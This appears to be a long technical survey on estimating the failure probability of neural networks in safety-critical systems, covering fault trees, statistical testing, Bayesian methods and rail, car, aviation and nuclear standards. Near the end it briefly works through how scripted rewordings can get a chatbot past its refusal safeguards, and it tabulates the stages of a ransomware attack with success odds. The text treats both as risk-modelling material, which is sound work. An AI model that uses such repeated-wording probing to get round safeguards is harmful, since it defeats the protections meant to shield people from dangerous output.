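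Real images have too many possible cells to test them all, so the researchers compressed the images to a few features, estimated how common each combination of features is, and tested the network only around a sample of known images. For small colour photographs, they compared an ordinary network with one trained on deliberately altered pictures. The ordinary network had the lower test error, 8.5 percent against 16.3 percent. The cell-based estimate reversed the order, at 31.5 percent for the ordinary network and 9.7 percent for the other. Which network is safer depends on how images will change in use. The method assumes that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, as if each pixel varied independently, but a change in lighting shifts many pixels together.

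Dong and colleagues also connect their estimate to a fault tree. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and power cables, and the tree's top event is "loss of a safe distance". They use keywords to look for hazards, as Kramer and colleagues do. One resulting chain of events starts when the network misclassifies a pipe or cable, and this chain becomes a branch of the tree. Engineers would choose a tolerable probability for the top event, work down the tree to find the highest error rate the network may have, and retrain the network until the estimate from cells is no higher than that rate.

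This is a sensible way to join the two, but the study does not carry it through to a probability for the top event. Dong and colleagues would base the target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they warn that such data may be lacking. The estimate also covers only whether the network names an object correctly. The study leaves to later work whether the network locates the object correctly and in time, and keeps track of it.

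### An obstacle detector for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates a hazard rate from a neural network's error rate for an unstaffed freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h on ordinary European tracks. A longer report on the same design, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), explains that the train's other control systems can be certified conventionally and that only the obstacle detection system needs a new kind of argument.

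The detector consists of three modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear. The dangerous event is a report of a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the limit for this is 1 in 10 million per hour.

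The analysis starts with a fault tree for a single module. The module can fail dangerously if its channels disagree and the voter that compares them mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail together. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that strict development has removed all design faults from the hardware and the ordinary software. The module can then fail only through random hardware failures or because a channel does not recognise an obstacle.

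The next step is a statistical test of the network. Two images that the network calls "obstacle" belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. The testers draw random images of obstacles until they have seen every class at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after the collector who wants a full set. For ℓ equally common classes, the expected number of draws is

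ℓ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/ℓ),

or about 29 for ten classes. Any obstacle the network misses lies outside all of these classes. So the testers imagine one more class, made up of missed obstacles that turn up with probability p_u, and keep drawing until they would almost certainly have seen one.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose this test because counting errors takes too many images when errors are rare, but the test seems unlikely to need fewer. By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one missed obstacle takes about 3/p_u images, and collecting the other classes as well can only take more. The classes are still useful for checking whether the test has included every kind of image that the network recognises as an obstacle.

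The third step is to check that a module's two channels miss obstacles independently. For each image, the testers find the pixels each channel relied on and use a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the network. But two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may show a dependence between channels whose misses are unrelated. And if two channels pass because one relies on edges and the other on surfaces, both may still miss a dark tree trunk in poor light. Counting how often the channels miss the same obstacle would measure this independence more directly.

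Finally, a Markov model describes an image's path through a module. Such a model lists a system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Here the states cover sensing, recognition, communication and voting, each of which can go wrong. With realistic figures, the sensors and the voter hardly affect the result, which is almost exactly the product of the two channels' miss rates. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle or a badly degraded view twice a day.

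| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | assumed | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 in a billion |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 in 10 billion |

The final figure is almost 300 times below the limit. By itself, a single module would fail about 1.3 times in 10,000 hours, which is far above it. (The paper prints about half that figure, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

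The multiplication is deduced, but nothing in the table was measured on this train. The miss rate of 4 percent is an example chosen after looking at published results, and the statistical test is still only a proposal. Whether the modules fail independently matters much more than the exact miss rate, since a few thousand images would be enough to check a rate of 4 percent. To stay within the limit, all three modules can miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million. A single module misses 1,600 in a million, so the modules can share only about 1 in 1,300 of their misses, even though they all use cameras and look at the same track. The networks that Nagao and Machida compared shared a far larger fraction of their misses.

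A detector can meet the limit with mediocre parts if their failures really are independent. That is a safer conclusion than the one Gleirscher and colleagues draw, which is that the six-channel detector is already certifiable. The six-channel detector would also brake whenever any channel raised a false alarm, and the study does not estimate how often that would happen.

### Replacing the network with a table

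A train either detects an obstacle or does not. Many other systems use a network repeatedly, and one wrong answer does no harm if the next few are right. One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

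Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, analyse this system by replacing the network with a table. They sort the aircraft's possible positions into 15 boxes, five for distance from the centreline times three for direction. From labelled images, they count how often the network reports each box when the aircraft is really in a given one. Dividing by the row total turns the counts into probabilities:

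P(report y | true box s) = count(s, y) / total count for s

The rest of the system needs no statistics, because the controller's response to each report and the aircraft's movement after each command are known. Together with the table, they form a Markov chain, from which a program can calculate the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. The size of the network makes no difference, because the program does not analyse its internals.

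Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images. The network's direction estimate was correct for 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight in the dark, the network classified it as turned to one side 621 times and as straight only 499 times. An error like this keeps pushing the aircraft the same way. The results cover two stretches of 20 time steps each, with at least a 90 percent chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

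| Light on the two stretches | Highest probability of leaving the safe area |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

A single table for all images overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. This is another reason to use cells, but here the analysis also shows how the errors affect the aircraft. In bright light the network often misjudges the direction, but the controller usually recovers.

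The stretches can also go together in any order. Suppose some condition on the aircraft's position holds at the start of a stretch and is certain to hold again at the end if nothing has gone wrong. If the failure probability on any such stretch is at most ε, then over k stretches it is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright stretches, Watson and colleagues find a condition that works with ε = 0.01, so the probability of a failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6 percent. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they need ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 percent after only five stretches, which is correct but too high to be of much use for taxiing at night.

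They also studied a simulated race car with a laser scanner. On straight track, they proved a failure probability of zero over any distance, for a wide range of starting positions. The proof assumes that the error probabilities in the table are correct. The table assigns zero probability to any error that never appeared in the 1,000 simulated test readings for each position, but by the rule of three, such an error could still occur up to about 3 times in 1,000.

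A more important assumption is that the network makes a fresh draw from the table at every step, but consecutive camera images look much alike. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its network misses a pedestrian in three images in a row, and the network misses 10 percent of images. With fresh draws, this happens one time in 1,000. If the network misses the pedestrian because of a dark coat, which is still there in the next image, it can happen up to one time in 10. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all situations in the same box and the same light alike, and say that the computed probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt". Engineers could reduce the problem by measuring runs of errors in recorded drives instead of errors in single images.

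### Adding test results to what engineers already believe

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually also know something about the network before the test, from earlier versions or from the care they took in development, and Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. They state how likely they think each possible failure rate is, which is called the prior, and then update it with the test results.

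A complete prior contains far more detail than anyone knows. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests show few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on this invented detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited claim. The example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) is "80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors fit such a claim, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

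For the camera network, suppose the engineers are 80 percent confident, before testing, that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. They want to be 95 percent confident that it meets its allowance of 9 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 80 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that fits the claim. It puts the other 20 percent just above 9 in 10,000, where the network is unacceptable but tests have the most trouble showing it. After n demands without a miss, the confidence that the network meets its allowance is

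θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

with θ = 0.8, ε = 1/10,000 and p = 9/10,000. It reaches 95 percent after about 1,950 demands, compared with 3,330 by the rule of three.

| Confidence before testing | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,680 |
| 80% | 1,950 |
| 90% | 930 |

An analyst could make the same 80 percent claim but spread the other 20 percent evenly over all higher miss rates, up to a network that misses everyone. Most of those rates are so high that a short test rules them out, so after only 100 clean demands the analyst would be more than 99 percent confident, while the conservative calculation gives 81 percent. The difference comes from how the analyst spread the 20 percent, not from anything the engineers knew.

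A partial prior helps most when the network misses no pedestrians in the test. After a single miss, the most pessimistic prior can put the 80 percent at a miss rate of zero, which the miss has ruled out, and the confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the engineers also have to state the lowest miss rate the network could have. If they are sure that it misses at least 1 pedestrian in 100,000, one miss raises the number of demands needed to about 6,800, while the classical calculation needs only 5,300.

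The 80 percent is a judgement, whereas the update is deduced and the clean demands are measured. So far nobody has a good way to arrive at that percentage. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, suggest building it up from the stages of development. They split the network's error into a part that no classifier could avoid, because people disagree about the correct labels, a part due to the chosen architecture, and a part due to imperfect training. Good work at each stage should reduce the corresponding part. This seems reasonable, but they call it an initial idea and give no rule for turning a careful choice of architecture into a percentage. Dong and colleagues offer their estimate from cells as another source of prior knowledge, but an engineer who used it would have to allow for errors that could go undetected in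 empty cells.

The published theorems also assume that demands are independent and that neither the network nor its surroundings change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that partly relax the assumption of no change. They let engineers apply a vehicle's safe record to a changed version if they can argue that the change was an improvement. Cars need enormous test distances, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a prior could make the distance feasible if confidence is already fairly high. The decision to put the car on the road then depends partly on that earlier confidence, so an assessor should examine it at least as closely as the test results.

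### How far to trust the evidence

A test result can mislead for reasons that its sample size does not show. The labels may be wrong, for instance, or the images too easy. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with doubts of this kind. It expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

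The opinion can also be discounted when its source is doubtful. With trust t in the test, belief and disbelief are both multiplied by t, and whatever is left over becomes uncertainty. Here are three illustrative tests of the claim that the network detects a pedestrian:

| Test | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 detected | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9,800 of 10,000 detected | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
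| 9,800 of 10,000 detected, 90% trust in the test | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Adding more images removes nearly all the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but the uncertainty in the last row goes down only if someone checks the labels or the choice of images.

In experiments for *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), Herd and Burton found that single figures for a network's performance tend to be too high. Their method combines a main measurement with secondary evidence about how far to trust it. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives an example with recall, the share of real objects that a network finds. The measured recall was 98 percent, and a cautious estimate allowing for measurement uncertainty was 96 percent. The researchers then considered how well calibrated the network was, for example whether answers it scores at 0.9 are right about nine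 times in ten. That lowered the cautious estimate to about 95 percent, so a network required to reach 96 percent would no longer pass.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to judge whether measurements show that a network meets a safety requirement. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) applies the same logic to contracts like Burton's, which link guarantees to assumptions. The arithmetic is clear in all of this work, but someone still has to choose a figure such as the 90 percent in the table. Writing the figure down lets an assessor object to it.

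A safety case has the same mixture of deductive and inductive steps, in the logical sense of those words rather than the sense of the direction in which an engineer reads a tree. A deductive step, such as the one from the cut sets to the formula for the braking car's failure probability, has to be valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An inductive step, such as the one from 3,330 clean demands to a claim about next winter's pedestrians, only makes its conclusion more likely, so it has to be strong enough for the risk involved. If the tree lacks a branch, more test data cannot correct that.

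Even a valid argument can leave much doubt about its conclusion if it depends on many uncertain claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which must be right. Being 95 percent confident in the conclusion requires 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 50 such components, each would need 99.9 percent. Multiplying assumes that the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts instead gives an upper bound on the total doubt whether or not they are independent, which for seven components is 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 percent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate lines of argument for the same claim might help, much as a second sensor does.

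For the braking car, the doubt about the argument can matter more than the number the argument produces. Suppose the engineers have calculated that the car fails to brake on 3 demands in a million, and are 95 percent confident in the reasoning. If they are wrong, perhaps because the radar misses everyone the camera misses, the true figure is about 1 in 1,000. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

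0.95 × 3/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 53 in a million,

and nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent. Reducing that doubt to 1 percent would bring the figure down to about 13 in a million. Making the brakes, the controller and both sensors perfect on paper, with the same doubt about the reasoning, would bring it down only to 50.

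## What sector standards and assessors accept

In most safety-critical industries, an independent assessor must accept the safety argument for a system, and assessors start from the industry's standards. Committees wrote most of these standards for hardware and hand-written software and, as of December 2026, are still revising several. So far they have mostly kept fault trees for the system around the neural network. For the network itself, they ask for statistical test results and records of the data and training, or they advise against using a neural network.

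### What IEC 61508 advises against

Engineers sometimes treat IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, as a near-ban on AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets the standard to mean that AI is not recommended above safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1.

The entry behind this reading covers only the use of AI to correct faults in a system, which a network that looks for pedestrians does not do. It is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a table of software design techniques, next to other ways of coping with faults, such as retrying a failed operation. "Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden", since a developer can still use the technique by justifying it to the assessor.

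That does not make approval easy, because the rest of the standard is written for software that people specified and designed. The IEC is reviewing the entry for the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until that edition is published, the 2010 second edition applies.

### Three classes of AI

The main guidance in the meantime is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

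- Class I: developers can build and review it with existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that reduces the risk enough.

One product can contain components from more than one class. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are in Class I, while the trained model is "more likely" in Class II or III. The braking example follows this division, with a conventional analysis for failures of the camera channel's equipment and ordinary software (E) and a different approach for a miss by the network (M).

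An annex to TR 5469, which covers only Class I, lists fault trees, event trees and cause-consequence diagrams from IEC 61508 as applicable to AI. It adds that the analysis should also consider how engineers prepare the data. A developer who cites the annex to justify a fault tree of a network's layers is probably citing guidance for a different kind of component.

Two of the problems the drafters list with checking trained models directly affect fault trees. First, training data replace the specification, so there are no individual requirements to trace. Second, safeguards interfere with each other. In conventional software, engineers usually design a separate safeguard for each risk and test it alone. In a network, the safeguard may be a set of extra training images, and adding images for one risk can change how the network handles another. The toy network's two conflicting repairs were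 a small example of such interference.

The document would allow developers to treat a model as Class I if research into the parts inside it could explain its behaviour completely. For now, it considers requiring such explanations for every Class II system impractical. It also warns that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

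TR 5469 also describes a way to specify person detection without defining what a pedestrian is. Standards for some protective sensors define detection by measurements, for example by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can divide that requirement among software functions and trace each one, even if the software uses AI. This probably works best where a sensor only has to detect that something has entered a marked zone, whereas a car also has to tell a person from a drifting plastic bag.

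One worked example in the report is a deep network that processes camera images for a car. The report puts it in Class II because methods can be named for each property the network needs. To specify the training data, for instance, developers might have two people label every image and a third check 10 percent of them. These precautions are sensible, but naming a method does not show that it reduces the miss rate to the required level, so a sceptical assessor could reasonably put the same network in Class III.

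### The evidence TR 5469 asks for

Where no proof is possible, TR 5469 has developers derive an acceptable failure rate for the AI from the goals for the whole system. They then choose the test size based on that rate and the confidence they need. This is essentially the argument for treating the network as one event with a measured probability. TR 5469 accepts that the method gives a statistical bound on errors rather than a hard upper limit, and that the bound holds if the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in use.

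They also advise including rare but dangerous events in the data more often than they occur in reality. In the earlier example, the network missed 70 percent of pedestrians in dark coats at dusk and 1 in 5,000 of the others, but a random test of 3,330 demands would include only about three dark coats at dusk. If testers raise their share to 10 percent, it includes 333, which is enough to reveal the problem. But the raw miss rate becomes

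0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/5,000 ≈ 7%,

almost 80 times the true rate of 9 in 10,000. Before entering a figure in the fault tree, the analyst has to weight each condition by how often it occurs in use.

The advice on redundancy is weaker. TR 5469 reasonably recommends diverse teams, data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, but it then suggests using simulation to demonstrate "the absence of common cause failures" between redundant networks. Simulation can only show that shared failures are rarer than some limit set by the number of trials, and only for the conditions that someone programmed. The networks that Nagao and Machida compared in a simulator shared far more errors than would be expected by chance.

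Developers can also analyse the training process instead of the network. TR 5469 proposes failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each step can go wrong and what would follow, for steps such as collecting data and training the model. This gives the analyst recognisable events, such as a wrongly labelled batch of images, but not their effect on the miss rate. Delseny and colleagues found that effect intractable when they tried something similar for aircraft, rail and cars.

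The easiest systems to approve are those that keep the network out of the safety function. If engineers separate an AI component so that it cannot affect the safety function, existing standards apply whatever the component's class. Another example in the report is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Its navigation software is isolated from its safety functions, and only one of those, the protective stop, uses machine learning, so only that function needs the special argument. Engineers cannot use this approach when detecting a person is itself the safety function and only a network does it well enough.

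### From guidance to requirements

TR 5469 contains only guidance. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal for TS 22440 that existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, so ISO and IEC are writing requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use with existing safety standards. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

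A draft of the new IEC 61508 that BSI released for comment would apply directly to Class I software, but to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. If this rule is kept, developers will have a recognised way to get a neural network approved, though much will depend on how strict the final TS 22440 is.

Assessors have to rely on judgement. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, reaches a similar view. Its working group, which included former inspectors from Britain's workplace-safety and nuclear regulators, sees a gap in showing that AI complies with conventional good practice and wants developers to fill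 it with alternative safety arguments. British authorities accept an argument from first principles where no recognised code exists, and the guide recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

### Cars

The car industry has gone furthest in writing down what such an argument should contain. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024) extends the industry's standards for malfunctions and for triggering conditions to components that use AI. The committee considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for so many uses of a fast-changing technology, so the document focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project. It leaves hazard analysis to the existing vehicle standards. ISO already lists the document for revision.

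The road guidance has a clause on safety analysis. According to Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), engineers can apply or adapt several techniques from it, including fault trees, event trees, failure modes and effects analysis, STPA and Bayesian networks. The clause also has a section on analysis based on test results, which reverses the order of a classical fault tree analysis. Ansys, which sells software for safety analysis, itself advises treating the learned component as a black box.

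ISO/PAS 8800 requires an analysis of the AI system's outputs, but requires an analysis of the elements inside the system only "where reasonably practicable", as quoted in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. It also has an annex on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, which suggests that the committee still considers it possible to identify parts within them.

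Hawkins wrote the use case for BSI to show how the specification works on a network that detects road signs. It contains no fault tree and does not carry out the safety-analysis clause. It starts with an analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs the car will pass gives the allowed chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many images, so the engineers then set requirements for single images:

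- The network detects a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of images.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in at most about 1 percent of images.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Changing the requirement from signs to images can let the car miss too many signs. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one. A network that fails on 5 percent of images could lose each sign for a moment, which would do no harm. It could also fail on every image of 1 sign in 20, perhaps because those signs are faded or partly hidden. The car would then miss 10 signs, even though the network meets the requirement on average. Engineers could avoid this by also setting a limit on missed signs.

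The next step combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. For one type of sign, this is roughly the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of real signs found). A network that finds 90 percent of the signs with no false alarms scores 0.90 and passes, but it fails the requirement to detect signs in 95 percent of images. Hawkins tells engineers to justify the threshold against all three requirements, and on this reasoning 0.90 is too low.

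The use case also shows how hard it is to divide a network's work among its parts. Hawkins describes three functions: preparing the image, drawing a box round each object and classifying what is in the box. The chosen network, YOLO, draws and labels the boxes in a single pass, without a separate part for each task. An analyst could easily give each function its own event in a fault tree, but the tree could only record that a label was wrong, not trace the error to a classifier.

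Most of the evidence concerns data. The engineers list levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, which give 1,728 combinations, and they want images of every combination that can occur. Their collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Even if these were spread evenly, there would be fewer than one image per combination for each kind of sign, so the engineers fill some gaps with artificial images. People who did not develop the network assemble the final test set. The score stays above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If the car has to drive in thicker fog, the engineers can improve the network or restrict where the car may operate.

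### Railways

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, is more cautious. CENELEC, the European body responsible for it, circulated a draft amendment in April 2026, which the iTeh Standards catalogue lists as *Railway Applications*. Comments closed in June, and the catalogue gives April 2027 as the publication date. The amendment adds explanations but no new technical requirements, because the committee thinks standards for AI in safety-critical railway systems are still at an early stage.

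The draft makes much the same point as Aravantinos and Diehl, that in machine learning nobody breaks the requirements down in a way that leads to components. The program that trains the network is ordinary software, and developers would have to write it to the integrity level the function requires. The trained network needs additional evidence.

iTeh Standards' text lists four problems that the committee is not confident anyone can solve, either with existing techniques or with those under development:

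- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the network has learned the right function
- coping with deliberate attacks and with the lack of causal understanding.

This applies to the freight-train obstacle detector that Gleirscher and colleagues consider already certifiable. Their statistical test is meant to replace an analysis of the network's structure, and it depends on a representative sample of obstacles. The committee doubts that engineers can show enough about the network's structure or about whether the sample is representative. An assessor who follows the draft would probably ask for measurements from the actual train and for evidence that the detector's three modules do not miss the same obstacles, neither of which the study provides.

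The committee is less strict about AI that helps people write software. The amendment clarifies that the table with the entry on AI does not apply directly to support tools, and it advises on how to use these tools, for example to draft test cases. It recommends that developers record the version of any model a tool uses so that they can reproduce the tool's results.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

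A trained network breaks the chain of increasingly detailed requirements that DO-178C calls for in aircraft software. EASA and Daedalean worked out an approach that instead treats the network as a single component with a measured reliability. Their work was a research project and did not create a rule that applicants can follow.

Aviation's strictest limit, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, is about 1 in a billion per flight hour, far below anything a test of one network can show. A designer could allow the network to fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours and add a monitor that misses the problem 1 time in 100,000. The combined rate meets the limit only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If the monitor fails even 1 time in 1,000 in those conditions, the combined rate is 100 times the limit.

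What a regulator would accept is much less clear for nuclear plants. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), commissioned by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), examines whether existing rules suit AI. Its examples include autonomous vehicles for cleaning up old sites, software that warns operators when safety systems may be under stress, and the automation of simple tasks. The cleanup vehicles and the automation of simple tasks need not affect a reactor's safety functions.

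The warning software could affect a plant's probabilistic risk model, because operators may respond faster when it works and may wait for a warning when it doesn't. An analyst would then need the probability that the software gives no warning and the probability that operators notice the problem anyway. Engineers estimate relay failures from long operating records, but serious events at nuclear plants are so rare that there would be few real ones to train or test the software on. Simulated events could fill the gap only if someone could show that they resemble real ones. I expect regulators to accept such software as an extra aid long before they let a plant's operating company claim a lower accident probability because of it.

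### Where the sectors disagree

| Guidance | How far structural analysis goes | Evidence about the network | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: TR 5469 | up to the trained model | statistical tests, records of data and training | guidance, with requirements in draft |
| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | outputs, and elements inside where practicable | tests, data coverage, an assurance argument | published, due for revision |
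| Railways: EN 50716 | up to the trained software | conventional evidence plus additions not yet settled | draft amendment |
| Aircraft: EASA and Daedalean | up to the network | performance guarantee, known failure cases | research report |

The sectors agree more about fault trees than about whether anything can replace them inside a neural network. The car industry's committee expects that a good argument and enough testing will make up for the missing fault tree analysis. The railway committee is not yet confident that an argument and testing can do this.

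The difference may have as much to do with the industries as with the evidence. Trains have run safely for decades on signals and fixed equipment that do not need to recognise anything, so railways can wait to adopt neural networks. A driverless car cannot drive without perception, and it is usually compared with human drivers, who also miss pedestrians.

The standards also differ in wording. The entry in IEC 61508 concerns AI that corrects faults, while the corresponding entry in EN 50716, titled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", applies to the design of any safety-related railway software. If a company sold the same obstacle detector for cars and trains and submitted identical test results for both, the car assessor would have a published framework for judging them, while the railway assessor would have a list of unsolved problems to raise.

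## Whether the methods can be used for general-purpose models

The standards for cars, trains and aircraft start from a system with a known task. A pedestrian detector has one task and a limited operating domain, yet engineers still struggle to specify that task and list the conditions that matter. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, has no single task and may write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser.

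A fault tree needs a top event, and nobody can write a complete list of top events for a general-purpose model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list the resulting dangers beforehand. The operational profile is also less stable than a pedestrian detector's. The share of pedestrians in dark coats changes with the seasons, but the mix of requests to a language model can change as soon as someone connects it to a new tool. Many companies also build products on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the version they tested may not be the one in use.

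The third difference is that some people look for failures on purpose. Pedestrians do not choose their coats to fool a camera. Suppose a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and its safeguards fail at random on 1 in 10,000 of them. Someone with a script that tries 10,000 wordings gets through at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and can then publish the wording that worked. Until the developer fixes the problem, the failure rate for that request may be close to 100 percent. A measured average says little about a system whose users can choose the worst case.

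### The case for adapting the methods

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) accept that an advanced model is not assembled from parts that people designed. They still want to adapt fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks to AI because current practice is weaker. AI developers mostly test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if its score passes a threshold. The score measures a source of risk, but not how likely harm is, how bad it would be, or how much the safeguards reduce it.

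Touzet and colleagues studied how the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries handle risk. All five combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for everything else. Current AI models can't support such guarantees, so the paper calls for research into models that can be proven safe. Probabilities can be estimated sooner, if someone can describe how a model's ability would lead to harm.

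*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for estimating AI risk numerically. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They pick test scores that indicate how much an AI model could help, ask experts what each score implies for each step, and combine the answers. The risk is the product of how often someone starts the sequence, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. One of the paper's arguments for using numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage stays level, the error is obvious, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute.

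### Ransomware against a small company

The same researchers applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the nine analyses in full. In it, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

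They considered drawing an attack tree, a fault tree with the attacker's goal as the top event, but decided against it because a detailed tree fits only one computer network and experts would have had to estimate far too many probabilities. Instead they took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attack fails if any step fails, so in a fault tree the steps would be the inputs of a single AND gate. Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the figures describe attacks without useful help from AI.

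| Step | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in web-facing software | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run the attackers' own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable data and the backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
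| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | |

Scouting for victims and obtaining tools come first, but the researchers treat both as certain to succeed.

The numbers come from industry surveys, police and government reports, and a good deal of judgement. To estimate the number of criminal groups, the researchers start with about 700 partners of ransomware gangs. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40 percent of those attack companies of this size. Of the remaining 80, they assume that 40 percent both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about 10. For attacks per group per year, three lines of reasoning give 150, 350 and 400, and they settle on 200. They assume the 50 percent for running code after noting that roughly half of companies have software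 that might detect it.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Around 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly damage is

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

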